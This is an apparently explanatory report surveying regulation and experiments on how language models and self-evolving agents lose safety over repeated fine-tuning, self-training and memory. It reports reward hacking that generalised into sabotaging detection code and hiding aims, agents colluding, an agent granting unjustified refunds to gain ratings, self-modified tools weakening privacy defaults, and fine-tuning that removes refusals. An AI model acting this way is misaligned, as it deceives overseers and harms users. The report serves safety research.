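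Regulators from several countries have adopted similar principles in IMDRF's *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), which is also non-binding. Under these principles, changed software should still meet the performance requirements of the previously authorised version. If the requirement is 85% and the software starts at 90%, it could lose 5 points, but a series of small changes could not take it below 85% unless a later authorisation lowered the requirement. IMDRF also recommends comparing each change with the unchanged software, describing the combined effect of all changes where possible, and monitoring cumulative changes after release.

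### Rules for general-purpose AI

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under its safety chapter, a developer can treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model and skip some duties, such as bringing in outside evaluators. The new model must not create materially different ways of causing serious harm. It must also score no more than negligibly higher than the reference on quick capability tests and have no known differences that would increase risk. The developer may disregard minor gains in capability if they do not materially increase risk.

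The reference model must normally have gone through the Code's full risk assessment, although a model on the market before the Code appeared can also qualify. A developer could therefore move the reference forward from one assessed model to the next, and each in a series of minor gains could pass its comparison. The full assessment is the main protection against this, because it compares a model's risk with criteria the developer has set in advance, and not only with the previous model.

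A developer must also update its assessment if it has reason to think that its earlier case for acceptable risk no longer holds, for example because further training has materially changed what the model can do. Many small changes can together be material, so it makes sense to compare the current model with the one last assessed. But the Code sets no numerical threshold for a "material" change, and a developer who considered each update separately might never find a material one.

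Some companies have set numerical limits on how much change can accumulate before a model is evaluated again. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required a comprehensive assessment of any model notably more capable than the last model to have had one. It defined "notably more capable" as either a fourfold increase in *effective compute*, which combines computing power with improvements in algorithms, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Two twofold increases would therefore count as much as one fourfold increase. Google DeepMind's first *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, aimed for a new evaluation after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. Both companies have since revised these documents.

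Under such a rule, a chain of small changes can pass for a while but not indefinitely. The starting point for measuring change moves after each assessment, but the assessment compares the model with set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The company can still change those thresholds, and many releases can happen between assessments. At Cursor's pace of one every five hours, there would be nearly 900 in six months.

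These triggers also track capability, and a model can become more harmful without becoming more capable. If the chatbot's share of harmful answers rose by 0.01 percentage points with each of those 900 releases, it would rise by 9 points before the six-month limit required a new assessment. That assessment might still miss the change if it tested only for dangerous capabilities, as OpenAI's tests before release missed the flattery that led it to withdraw a GPT-4o update in April 2025. To prevent such a rise, the company would have to measure the share of harmful answers directly and compare it with a fixed limit before every release.

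## Experiments on repeated fine-tuning of language models

In experiments, fine-tuning often makes language models less safe, even when the training data are harmless. In one experiment, five rounds of fine-tuning on harmless data cut a safety score from 91.4 to 24.9. The drop per round first grew and then shrank, and the best remedy slowed the decline but didn't stop it. So far, researchers can rule out a decline over any number of updates only for much simpler systems, by certifying a whole region of parameter settings as safe in advance.

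### Refusals lost within a few updates

*Fine-tuning* means training a finished model further, usually on a small set of examples, to make it better at a particular job. In 2023 Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported that this can make a chatbot less likely to refuse dangerous requests, even if the examples contain nothing harmful. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes later work that found a sharp drop in refusals within five updates. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) shows the effect in two seven-billion-parameter models after training on maths problems, the sentiment of short texts, and code.

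In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, extra safety training until this rate was 0%. Then they fine-tuned it on 100 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions. After only 25 updates (five passes through the examples in batches of 20), the rate had risen to 85.7%, an average of 3.4 percentage points per update.

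The table gives the attack success rate before and after fine-tuning on 100 or 5,000 Alpaca examples. LoRA needs fewer computing resources than full fine-tuning because it trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged.

| Model | Method | Before | 100 examples | 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | all parameters | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | LoRA | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
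| Llama 3.1 8B, extra safety training | all parameters | 0% | 85.7% | 74.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, extra safety training | LoRA | 0% | 24.5% | 58.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | all parameters | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | LoRA | 7.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% |

When fine-tuning changed all the parameters, the first 25 updates did nearly all the damage to safety, and training for 50 times as many updates did no more. With LoRA, the damage came later and was still growing between 100 and 5,000 examples. By the time the damage from full fine-tuning levelled off, the models had deteriorated in other ways too, so the plateau is not reassuring. Llama's score on a general knowledge test fell from 69% to 28%, where guessing would give 25%.

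### Five tasks in a row

A company may adapt the same model to one field after another. In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B with LoRA on medicine, law, code, finance and science in turn, using 5,000 examples for each. Their safety score averages three percentages, which measure how often the model refuses harmful requests, how truthful its answers are, and how free they are from social bias. The table compares ordinary fine-tuning with their remedy, also called SafeAnchor, averaged over five runs.

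| After training on | Ordinary: score | Ordinary: loss | SafeAnchor: score | SafeAnchor: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 91.4 | | 91.4 | |
| medicine | 78.3 | 13.1 | 89.8 | 1.6 |
| law | 61.5 | 16.8 | 87.1 | 2.7 |
| code | 43.6 | 17.9 | 85.2 | 1.9 |
| finance | 32.7 | 10.9 | 83.4 | 1.8 |
| science | 24.9 | 7.8 | 81.6 | 1.8 |

With ordinary fine-tuning, the amount of safety lost per stage grew for three stages and then shrank. Guo, Wu and Yiu attribute the slowdown to a floor, since even a badly damaged model still refuses some requests. The figures are also consistent with each stage removing a roughly constant share of the remaining score, since each of the last three removed between 24% and 29% of it. Under either explanation, the losses level off only because the model has little safety left.

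Refusals alone cannot account for the fall. The combined score for truthfulness and freedom from bias must have been at least 174 out of 200 at the start, when the average was 91.4, and at most 75 at the end, when the average was 24.9. The order of the tasks made little difference. In all six orders of medicine, law and code, the score after three stages was between 40.5 and 44.9. The score of a second model, Mistral 7B, fell from 88.7 to 39.2.

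SafeAnchor first looks for the directions in parameter space that matter most for safety. In each layer, about eight directions accounted for 90% of the measured sensitivity. During training, it removes most or all of each update's movement along these directions, which it recalculates after every task. It also penalizes changes in the model's answers to safety-related prompts. After each task, it measures the refusal rate on 200 separate prompts and, if the rate is below 95% of the original, briefly trains the model on safety again.

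Most of the improvement came from the restriction on directions, which raised the score after three stages from 43.6 to 82.4. The penalty added 1.3 points and the monitor 1.5. SafeAnchor reduced usefulness only slightly, with an average score on the three tasks of 61.4, compared with 62.7 for ordinary fine-tuning.

SafeAnchor still lost about two points per stage, with no sign of levelling off. The model kept 93.2% of its original safety score after three stages and 89.3% after five, although the aim was to keep 95% of the refusals. SafeAnchor's penalty compares each model with the one from the previous stage, so the reference changes at every stage. Its monitor compares each model with the original, which should limit the total loss of refusals. But the monitor does not test truthfulness or bias, and it cannot reject an update. Training moves on to the next task after at most 400 steps of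 repair, whatever the result.

### Choosing what the model learns from

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, looked for the training examples that weaken a model's safety. They fine-tuned three models on general instructions, school maths, medical questions and reading comprehension, in that order. For each example, they calculated the length of its gradient, which measures how strongly training on the example would change the parameters. Their method leaves out examples with an unusually high or low error and trains on the 20% of each batch whose gradients are closest to the median length.

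They tested each model on 520 harmful requests after every task. The table gives the attack success rate averaged over the four stages and three runs.

| Model | All examples | Random selection | Gradient-based selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 36.7% | 31.1% | 10.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.2% | 31.9% | 18.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 16.6% | 11.8% | 6.0% |

Because Bach and colleagues report only this average, their results do not show whether the loss per stage grew. They say that the rate varied a lot from stage to stage. For Llama with gradient-based selection, the standard deviation was 17.3 points, almost as large as the 18.3% average, so some stages must have been much worse than average.

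The examples with the longest gradients mostly had very short answers, 11.5 tokens on average, where the chatbot would normally have written more. Their content was not suspicious. When Bach and colleagues shortened the long gradients instead of removing the examples, the rate for Qwen2.5 fell only from 36.7% to 31.2%. A penalty on the KL divergence from the original model gave 33.5%. In these experiments, limiting the size of each update therefore protected refusals much less than choosing better examples.

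Selecting training examples carefully may not be enough to preserve safety when fine-tuning changes all the parameters. Guo, Chen and colleagues used two published methods to pick the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety, but fine-tuning on them still raised the attack success rate above 52% in every case.

In Bach and colleagues' experiments, swapping the order of the maths and medical tasks cut Llama's average rate from 31.9% to 7.8% under random selection. If each task added a fixed amount of harm, the two orders would differ only at the stage after the second task, so a 24-point gap in the four-stage average would require a 96-point gap at that stage. The damage from a task more likely depends on what the model learned before, although the large variation between stages makes the size of this effect uncertain. A developer therefore can't measure each task's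 damage separately and add up the results.

A different remedy is to train the model to keep the original model's output probabilities. Ruellan (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, tested this on two models that learned code generation, German summaries and science questions in sequence. The method largely prevented the loss of safety, lowering the attack success rate by 5.4 points on average, but it also raised the refusal rate on harmless requests by 5.1 points.

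### Why damage can start suddenly

Training a language model on maths can affect its safety, even though only a few of the billions of directions in which its parameters can move seem to matter for refusals. A random update to a model with seven billion parameters would put about one billionth of its squared length into any eight given directions, so it should almost never affect safety. Springer and colleagues offer an explanation for why training on maths has this effect.

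They measure safety by the average log-probability that the model gives to ideal responses, such as refusals of harmful requests. They assume that this measure is sharply curved in a few directions, so even a small move along them reduces safety substantially. If the model moves a distance y in such a direction, safety falls by about ½λy², where λ is the curvature.

Training that looks safe at first can later change sensitive parameters, as a model with two parameters shows. Suppose x is harmless, y is sensitive, both start at zero, and the training loss is −x − cxy. Gradient descent then changes x at the rate 1 + cy and y at the rate cx. At first only x changes, but as x grows, y starts to change too. After a short time t, x is about t and y is about ct²/2, so the safety loss, λy²/2, is about λc²t⁴/8.

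For a real model, the path from the starting point θ* is

θ(t) − θ* = −t·g + (t²/2)·Hg + smaller terms

Here g is the gradient of the training loss at the start and H is the matrix of its second derivatives. The first term may lie almost entirely outside the sensitive directions while the second points directly into them. γ measures how strongly Hg points into the sensitive directions, weighted by their curvature. The displacement in those directions then grows at least as fast as γt²/2, apart from smaller terms. The safety loss grows roughly as the square of this displacement, so it grows at least as fast as t⁴.

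Doubling the training time then multiplies this lower bound by sixteen. If the loss follows the bound and is 0.01 after 10 updates, it will be 0.16 after 20 and 2.56 after 40. Over 100 updates, the first update would cause one hundred-millionth of the total loss and the last 16 half of it, so a developer who checked the first few updates would find almost none of the loss.

### What the t⁴ result leaves open

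The theorem covers only an early stretch of training, up to some unspecified time t₀. It can explain a sudden onset of safety loss, but after t₀ the loss could keep growing, level off or fall. In the SafeAnchor experiment, ordinary fine-tuning on two tasks reduced safety 2.3 times as much as fine-tuning on one, far less than sixteen times. This does not refute the theorem, because the safety measures differ and each task took more than 900 updates, which may have gone well beyond t₀.

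The assumptions are also idealised. The original model must give exactly the ideal probabilities for every safety-related response, and training must follow a smooth path instead of taking noisy steps. Springer and colleagues say their results also hold under a weaker version of the first assumption. They have not measured γ, because calculating the necessary second derivatives for language models still takes too much computation.

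The t⁴ bound also requires the error in the estimated safety loss to be negligible. This error is proportional to the cube of the model's whole displacement, including the harmless part, which grows as t. The error can therefore grow as t³, which is larger than t⁴ early in training. This problem does not arise in the two-parameter example, because moving x has no effect on safety.

The experiments test parts of the explanation, but not the growth over time. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 3B on seven datasets and had another AI model rate the models' answers to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5. They confirmed that sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions. They also calculated an *overlap score*, which measures how far fine-tuning moved the parameters along these directions.

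When training updated all the parameters, the overlap score was mostly higher for datasets that made the models more harmful. Llama's harmfulness rating, for example, was 1.11 before fine-tuning, 1.38 after training on 100 maths problems and 3.65 after training on bad medical advice. One dataset of apparently harmless instructions led to a rating of 3.70 without a clearly higher overlap score. With LoRA, the overlap score showed no clear link with harm, and in two cases Llama's rating was essentially unchanged, at 1.10.

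Springer and colleagues argue that existing defences fail because they protect a fixed set of directions while the sensitive directions change during training. SafeAnchor's results only partly support this. When it did not recalculate the directions after each task, its score after three tasks was 80.1 instead of 85.2, so the changes matter, but that is still much better than the 43.6 from ordinary fine-tuning. In the example with two parameters, removing the y part of every update would keep y at zero for ever, so the bending of the path cannot defeat such a defence by itself, though a change in which directions are sensitive can.

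### Refusals that no longer control the answer

Guo, Chen and colleagues argue that fine-tuning on harmless data leaves a model's internal recognition of harmful requests largely intact, but that this recognition no longer determines the answer. They checked after each layer whether the model favoured words of refusal or words of compliance. In the fine-tuned model, the refusal signal still grew from layer to layer, but the compliance signal rose earlier and ended higher.

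They also copied the internal state of the safe model into the fine-tuned one, one layer at a time. Copying the last layer restored 97% of the difference between the two signals, but that layer's state almost completely determines the next word, so copying it would restore the refusal wherever the damage was. Copying earlier layers restored less, which is more informative because it suggests that the later layers override the refusal.

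The best evidence for this account is that refusals are easy to restore. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, training on ten refusal examples brought the attack success rate back to 0%. After fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless examples, it took 50 refusal examples. Starting each answer with an apology, without any training, cut the rate from 85.7% to 34.9% in one model and from 59.6% to 2.1% in another.

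The two accounts are partly compatible. In both, safety depends on a few sensitive directions, and a path that bends into them could weaken the last layers' response to the refusal signal. The accounts differ more in their implications for developers. If the recognition of harm survives fine-tuning, a developer can easily repair the model after each round, and the damage to the model need not accumulate. The repair would not undo harm to people who used the model in the meantime, and it can damage other abilities. In one case, a reading test score fell by 10.6 points after the repair.

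Recognition may not survive every kind of fine-tuning. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training on ten *harmful* examples steadily displaced the internal directions associated with refusal. An intact refusal direction doesn't prove that a model is safe, either. In one of Ruellan's two models, refusals mostly survived even when the refusal direction was removed, so a developer who monitors only that direction could misjudge the model.

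The experiments on sequences of tasks all used open models with at most eight billion parameters. According to earlier research cited by Bach and colleagues, larger models return more readily to the behaviour they had before safety training, but these experiments did not test this.

### Checking updates one at a time

SafeAnchor's slow decline would pass a rule that compares each version only with the one before it. If each version could score up to five points less than the last, all five SafeAnchor stages would pass, since none lost more than 2.7 points, but the total loss would be 9.8 points. If the five-point limit applied to the total loss from the original model, the third stage would fail, because the loss had reached 6.2 points by then.

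Small losses are also hard to detect. With a refusal rate of 90% and 200 fresh prompts for each version, the measured difference between two versions typically shifts by about three points by chance, so the test would often miss a real loss of two points. Five such losses add up to ten points, which is easier to detect, and this is another reason to compare each version with the original model.

A model can also be close to failure while still refusing most harmful requests. Earlier work found that small random changes to a model's parameters have little effect on refusals, but that refusals collapse abruptly once the changes exceed a certain size. Bach and colleagues use this to measure a model's safety margin by testing how well its refusals survive many random changes. In Qwen2.5, fine-tuning on the selected examples cut this margin from 78.5 to 65.5, while the attack success rate rose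 only from 2.1% to 5.8%. Measuring the margin could therefore give an earlier warning than testing refusals alone, but it requires many tests of each version of the model.

### Certifying a region of safe updates

If a developer could prove that every parameter setting in some region is safe, any number of updates would be safe as long as the parameters stayed inside that region. If an update took them outside, the developer could move them back to the region's edge. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) does this with a box, which gives each parameter a lowest and a highest permitted value.

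Suppose a model computes w₁ + 2w₂ for some input, and its answer is right if the result is above 2. If w₁ is between 0.4 and 0.6 and w₂ is between 0.9 and 1.1, the result is between 2.2 and 2.8, so every setting in this box gives the right answer. For a neural network, the method computes these lower and upper limits layer by layer. It enlarges the box as far as it can while the worst case still meets the requirement.

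The worst case is calculated from a finite set of test examples, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. With 10,000 fresh examples and a 1% chance of error, the certified accuracy must be about 1.5 percentage points above the required accuracy. This 1% chance covers every later update, because the calculation includes every setting in the box. A developer who tests each update separately has to divide the 1% among all the tests.

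It is hard to make the box large enough for the model to learn anything. The calculated limits become looser with every layer, and in deep networks the early layers may hardly be able to change. A model that has to meet several requirements must stay where their boxes overlap, and each new requirement can only shrink this overlap. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits, small photographs and text classifiers. For the photographs, they allowed only the network's last layer to change after the first task. They certified average accuracy, which would not rule out a rare catastrophic answer.

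*SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) applies the same idea to agents that learn by trial and error, and obtains a stricter guarantee. The method lists every situation in which some action could be dangerous, and certifies a box of parameter values within which the agent's preferred action is safe in all of them. If the parameters are moved back into the box after every update, the agent stays safe on the old task however long it trains on a new one. The guarantee requires that the agent always takes its preferred action and that the list is complete. A complete list is feasible in the small grid worlds tested in the paper, such as one where an agent must avoid holes in the ice, but nobody could list every dangerous conversation for a chatbot.

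A developer might instead try to identify the parameters responsible for a language model's safety and limit how much fine-tuning changes them. No proof guarantees that this works, and *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026) casts doubt on its reliability. The study tested four identification methods and found that the parameters they identified overlapped poorly across datasets. Protecting the parameters identified with one dataset could therefore leave many of those identified with another free to change.

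## Experiments on models that learn from their own output or experience

In the fine-tuning experiments, researchers chose the training data. Some models instead learn from text they have generated or from records of their own past actions, so one violation can make the next more likely. We can then infer little about the hundredth violation from a bound on the first. In most experiments, agents that learned this way became less safe, but few of the studies ran long enough to show whether safety would keep declining.

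### When one violation causes others

Suppose a developer trains each version of a chatbot partly on the previous version's answers. Every version gives one harmful answer by chance, and each harmful answer causes, on average, m harmful answers in the next version. Version n then gives an average of

1 + m + m² + ⋯ + m^(n−1)

harmful answers.

| m | Version 1 | Version 10 | Version 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
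| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 6.5 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 1.1 | 1 | 15.9 | 137,796 |

If m is below 1, the sum never exceeds 1/(1 − m). Feedback then multiplies the harm by a fixed factor but doesn't change whether the total is finite. For example, if violations that happen by chance shrink as 1/t² and add up to 1.645, an m of 0.9 raises the total to 16.45. If m is above 1, the expected harm from a single violation grows without limit, even if no other violation happens by chance. In practice, m must fall as harmful answers become common, because the share of harmful answers can't exceed 100%.

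A short experiment may not reveal which case applies. The results for m = 0.9 and m = 1.1 differ by a factor of 2.4 at version 10 and by a factor of almost 14,000 at version 100. A chain of violations can also die out by chance. If m = 1.1 and the number of follow-on violations has a Poisson distribution, about 82% of chains that start from one violation die out. A researcher who started five such chains would have a 38% chance of seeing all of them die out.

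### Training on generated data

In the simplest case of feedback, each model in a series trains on text or images generated by earlier models. The models' quality can decline from one generation to the next, which researchers call *model collapse*. In 2023, Shumailov and colleagues found model collapse in language models and simpler statistical models. In their experiments, each generation trained on a fixed number of samples from the previous model.

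Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that new data on the internet usually join the old data instead of replacing them. To see why this matters, suppose the first model estimates an average from 1,000 real measurements, with expected squared error v. It then generates 1,000 artificial measurements around its estimate for the next model to learn from. If each generation uses only the latest data, it inherits every earlier error and adds a new one of the same size, so the expected squared error after n generations is nv.

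If each generation trains on all the data so far, the i-th batch makes up only 1/i of the data when it is added. Its random error therefore shifts the estimate by 1/i as much as it would if the model trained on that batch alone. This adds v/i² to the expected squared error, where v is the expected squared error from the first batch. The total never exceeds π²/6 times v, or about 1.645v.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove this for linear regression, where v = σ²d/(T − d − 1) for d inputs, T examples per generation and noise with variance σ². They also consider a case in which generation i trains only on the latest model's output but gets i times as much of it, and so adds v/i.

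| Training data for generation n | Error after 10 generations | After 100 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| latest data only, fixed amount | 10v | 100v | none |
| latest data only, n times as much | 2.93v | 5.19v | none |
| all data so far, including the original | 1.55v | 1.635v | 1.645v |

The old data work much like a fixed reference. After 100 generations, the real measurements are only 1% of the total, but the error has almost stopped growing.

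The generated data still do not help in this example. A developer who stopped after the first model would have an error of v, and one who collected 100 batches of real data would have an error of about v/100. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) similarly cites earlier work in which accumulating generated data gave a worse final model than training on real data alone.

The bound also assumes that errors point in random directions. Suppose every batch of generated data is off by b in the same direction, perhaps because the developer keeps only the answers that users liked. With accumulation, the i-th batch then shifts the estimate by b/i, and the sum of these shifts grows without limit. The estimate is off by about 4.2b after 100 generations and 8.8b after 10,000. If each batch replaced the earlier data instead, the error would reach 99b after 100 generations, so accumulation slows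 this kind of drift but doesn't stop it.

### Tests on neural networks and later theory

Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested both approaches on language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters, trained on short children's stories. When generated stories replaced the old ones, each generation of models predicted real test stories less well than the last. When the stories accumulated, the error stayed the same or fell. The larger dataset explains only part of this difference, because models trained on an equally large but entirely generated dataset still got worse, though more slowly.

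Results for other kinds of data were less consistent. In a model that generates molecular structures, replacing the data increased the loss mostly in the first generation, and the loss changed little afterward. In a model that generates faces, the error grew slowly even when data accumulated, and details such as glasses disappeared. The theorem for linear regression therefore doesn't carry over exactly to neural networks. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists three sources of error that build up over generations: limited samples, models that cannot represent the data exactly, and imperfect training. The linear regression theorem covers only the error from limited samples.

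*When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulating data prevents collapse in sufficiently well-behaved statistical models, but that some models collapse severely despite it. Developers may train on only a sample of the accumulated data because using all of it would take too much computing power. According to *Position* (2025), the error then appears to level off in experiments, but nobody had proved that it must.

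*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) reaches a more pessimistic result, partly because it defines collapse differently. It proves that mixing real and generated data generally does not prevent collapse unless the generated share shrinks to zero. Here "collapse" means that the error stops falling towards zero as the dataset grows, whereas Gerstgrasser and colleagues mean that the error grows without limit over generations. Both results can hold, because an error can stop falling without ever becoming large. In the example of the average, if 0.1% of the data come from a source that is off by 10, the estimate stays off by 0.01 however much data the developer adds. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites 0.1% as a share that can be enough to halt progress.

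### Steady losses from self-training

*Self-evolving agents* change themselves as they work. They may retrain on tasks they set themselves, store notes about past tasks, write new tools, or reorganise the steps they follow. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tests how such changes affect safety. In one of the methods studied, Absolute-Zero, a model invents and solves coding problems, and a program checks the solutions. The problems contain nothing harmful, but all four models trained this way gave fewer safe answers to 400 harmful requests than they had before. The two coding models also almost stopped refusing requests for malicious software.

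| Model | Safe answers before | After | Malicious code refused before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.0% | 59.5% | | |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 64.8% | 57.0% | | |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 70.5% | 63.5% | 31.3% | 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 14B | 66.5% | 60.8% | 32.5% | 5.0% |

Shao and colleagues repeated the training on the two smaller models for 200 steps and tested them every ten steps to see how the loss developed. The share of safe answers fell gradually during training. This is fairly good evidence that the loss accumulates steadily, since no single step accounts for it, but 200 steps are too few to show where it would end.

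The loss of safety also depended on how the model learned. Absolute-Zero uses reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for its own successful attempts. When Shao and colleagues instead fine-tuned the 7B coding model to reproduce the correct solutions from that training, its share of safe answers fell to 52.25%, compared with 63.5% after reinforcement learning. They suggest that pressure to perform the task matters more than anything harmful in the data. They call the comparison preliminary, and it covers one model. Another possible explanation is that fine-tuning moved the model further from the original, which would fit the link *RL's Razor* found between KL divergence and forgetting.

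An agent's behaviour can also decline gradually without retraining. In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to use a coding tool on hard maths problems, then put a growing record of easy problems in its prompt. The model lost 0.5 points more for using the tool than for answering directly, and earned 5 points for a correct answer to a hard problem. The tool was therefore worth using on a hard problem if it raised the chance of success by more than ten percentage points. The table shows how often each model used the tool on hard problems. DPO and GRPO are two ways of training a model towards preferred behaviour.

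| Round | GPT-4.1-mini | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 4B with DPO | Qwen3 4B with GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 58.6% | 45.2% | 59.2% | 57.3% |
| 1 | 47.8% | 52.9% | 58.6% | 41.4% |
| 2 | 45.2% | 38.2% | 45.2% | 32.5% |
| 3 | 45.9% | 32.5% | 36.9% | 26.8% |
| 4 | 49.7% | 27.4% | 37.6% | 22.3% |
| 5 | 47.1% | 24.8% | 28.7% | 17.2% |

Han and colleagues describe this as a tipping point, but the figures for GRPO look more like steady decay, with each round removing 17% to 28% of the remaining tool use. The GRPO model ended up using the tool less than the model without this training, and its accuracy on hard problems fell from 59.2% to 45.2%. GPT-4.1-mini's tool use fell mostly in the first round and changed little afterwards. The experiment shows that a few rounds of easy successes can undo a trained habit, although skipping a tool is not in itself a safety violation.

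### An early rise that levels off

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, also left the models unchanged and gave agents a memory of earlier tasks, all harmless. For each step, the agent looked up the three most relevant entries. They tested seven models on three sets of harmful tasks, and the attack success rate rose in all 21 cases. On 100 harmful browser tasks, it rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

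When agents kept adding to their memory as they worked, the attack success rate usually rose early and then stayed high. In the longest run, an agent based on Qwen3 32B worked on harmless web tasks for more than 800 steps, and its rate rose from about 52% to just over 55%. Zhao and colleagues describe this as continued decline in safety. But a fixed memory that the agent did not update had already raised the same model's rate on the same test from 51.8% to 54.2%, so the longer run added little, if anything, to the effect of a fixed memory.

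One reason for the plateau may be that the agent retrieves only three entries at a time, however many it has stored. When Zhao and colleagues let it retrieve more, it became less safe, although each entry was harmless. If this explanation is right, a limit on retrieval would also limit the harm, while an agent with a growing context might keep becoming less safe.

The content of the memories matters, not just their length. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the memories with equally long general instructions, GPT-4o's rate on the browser tasks was 38%, compared with 51% with memories. Most memories described how to get things done, and few gave reasons to refuse. Some of the increase came from greater competence. Among the responses that memory turned from safe to unsafe, 5% to 39% changed mainly because memory helped the agent write its plan in the required format. The share varied by test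 and model, and was zero for one model.

### Sudden changes and thresholds

Memory can also change an agent's behaviour abruptly. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service and gave the agent ten test requests every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly collapsed. According to the logs, the agent had shortly before refunded a customer who made an unreasonable request, and had received a high rating. It then started giving refunds to get good ratings. A developer who measured the average change over the first 50 rounds would have found almost no change. The experiment shows that such a collapse can happen, but a single scenario with ten test requests is too little to estimate how often.

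With several agents, the threshold can be the number of agents that misbehave. Han and colleagues had eight agents play a game in which each decided whether to collude. If at least t of them colluded, the colluders' capital grew by 20%, and otherwise it shrank by 20%. The other agents' capital stayed the same. All agents saw the results before the next round.

An agent that wants to maximise its expected capital should collude if it thinks success is more likely than not. If each of the other seven agents colludes independently with the same probability, success becomes more likely than not once that probability exceeds about 9% for t = 2, 36% for t = 4, 64% for t = 6 and 91% for t = 8. Above this threshold, colluding raises an agent's expected capital and so attracts more colluders, while below it collusion tends to fail and die out. Here m, which was constant in the chatbot calculation,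 depends on how many agents already collude.

The experiment's results are consistent with this. Over three rounds, collusion rose when t was 2 or 4 and fell when t was 6 or 8, often almost to zero. Training against collusion lowered the first-round rate for t = 4 from 76.8% to 57.1% with DPO and 35.7% with GRPO. The GRPO rate is just below the threshold of 36%, so chance could move the group either way. In one game with GRPO-trained agents, five of the eight colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third. Training that halves the violation rate can therefore prevent a cascade or only delay it, depending on whether the group ends up below or above the threshold.

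### Studies that measure only before and after

In *SEABENCH*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) tested personal assistants that could rewrite their instructions, their rules for storing memories, or their tools. Each agent first worked through five tasks that gave it reasons to change itself. Then, with further changes switched off, it took five safety tests, as did a copy that had never changed. One agent had rewritten a tool to remove private details only on request instead of by default.

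In tests by Das and colleagues, agents that had modified themselves failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%), while unchanged copies failed 833 of 3,435 (24%). In 514 cases only the changed agent failed, and in 242 only the unchanged one did, so self-modification sometimes prevented a failure as well. These figures cover every version of the tasks the researchers tried, which makes them a fairer comparison than the more striking result from 720 safety tests, where the changed agents failed 316 and the unchanged copies none. The researchers had searched for tests with exactly that outcome, rewriting each task up to five times, so the zero is largely a product of the search.

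Even this gap probably overstates the effect in ordinary use, because the search favoured tasks on which changed agents failed. The experiment also compared only two states of an agent, so it can't show whether five more learning tasks would have added as much harm as the first five. The changed agents were riskier but completed 47.2% of the final test tasks, compared with 35.7% for the unchanged ones.

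Some of the largest losses that Shao and colleagues found have the same limitation. After three rounds of collecting notes on programming tasks, a coding agent's refusal rate for malicious code fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. In another experiment, 20 rounds of automatic changes to an agent's workflow lowered the refusal rate from 36.3% to 5.6%. The agent could have lost about 1.5 percentage points in every round, or a single bad change could have caused the whole drop. A single change is plausible because the final workflow generated three answers and tended to select the more complete malicious programs.

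### Cheating that generalises and spreads

*Reward hacking* means getting a high score without doing the task as intended, for instance by making a program stop early so that its tests appear to pass. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied what else a model learns when training rewards such cheating. They taught a model about possible cheats and then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways the training had not rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users and hiding its aims. When they asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

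Counting each cheat as a small, separate violation would have missed most of this harm. Ordinary safety training restored good behaviour in chats but not in tasks where the model acted as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting worked better. The model still learned to cheat, but the cheating no longer led to the other kinds of misbehaviour. The harm from a violation may therefore depend on how the model interprets the violation, as well as on how often it happens.

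Cheating may also spread from one agent to another, as collusion did in the game that Han and colleagues studied. Suppose each honest neighbour of a cheating agent has a 40% chance of copying it. A cheater with three honest neighbours then produces 1.2 new cheaters on average, enough for cheating to keep spreading. With two honest neighbours, the average is 0.8 and the spread tends to die out. A developer could estimate the chance of copying by comparing agents that have a cheating neighbour with agents that have none. The estimate would be rough, because some agents may have several cheating neighbours, and an agent that started cheating by itself also has a cheating neighbour if another agent copied it.

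### How well remedies work

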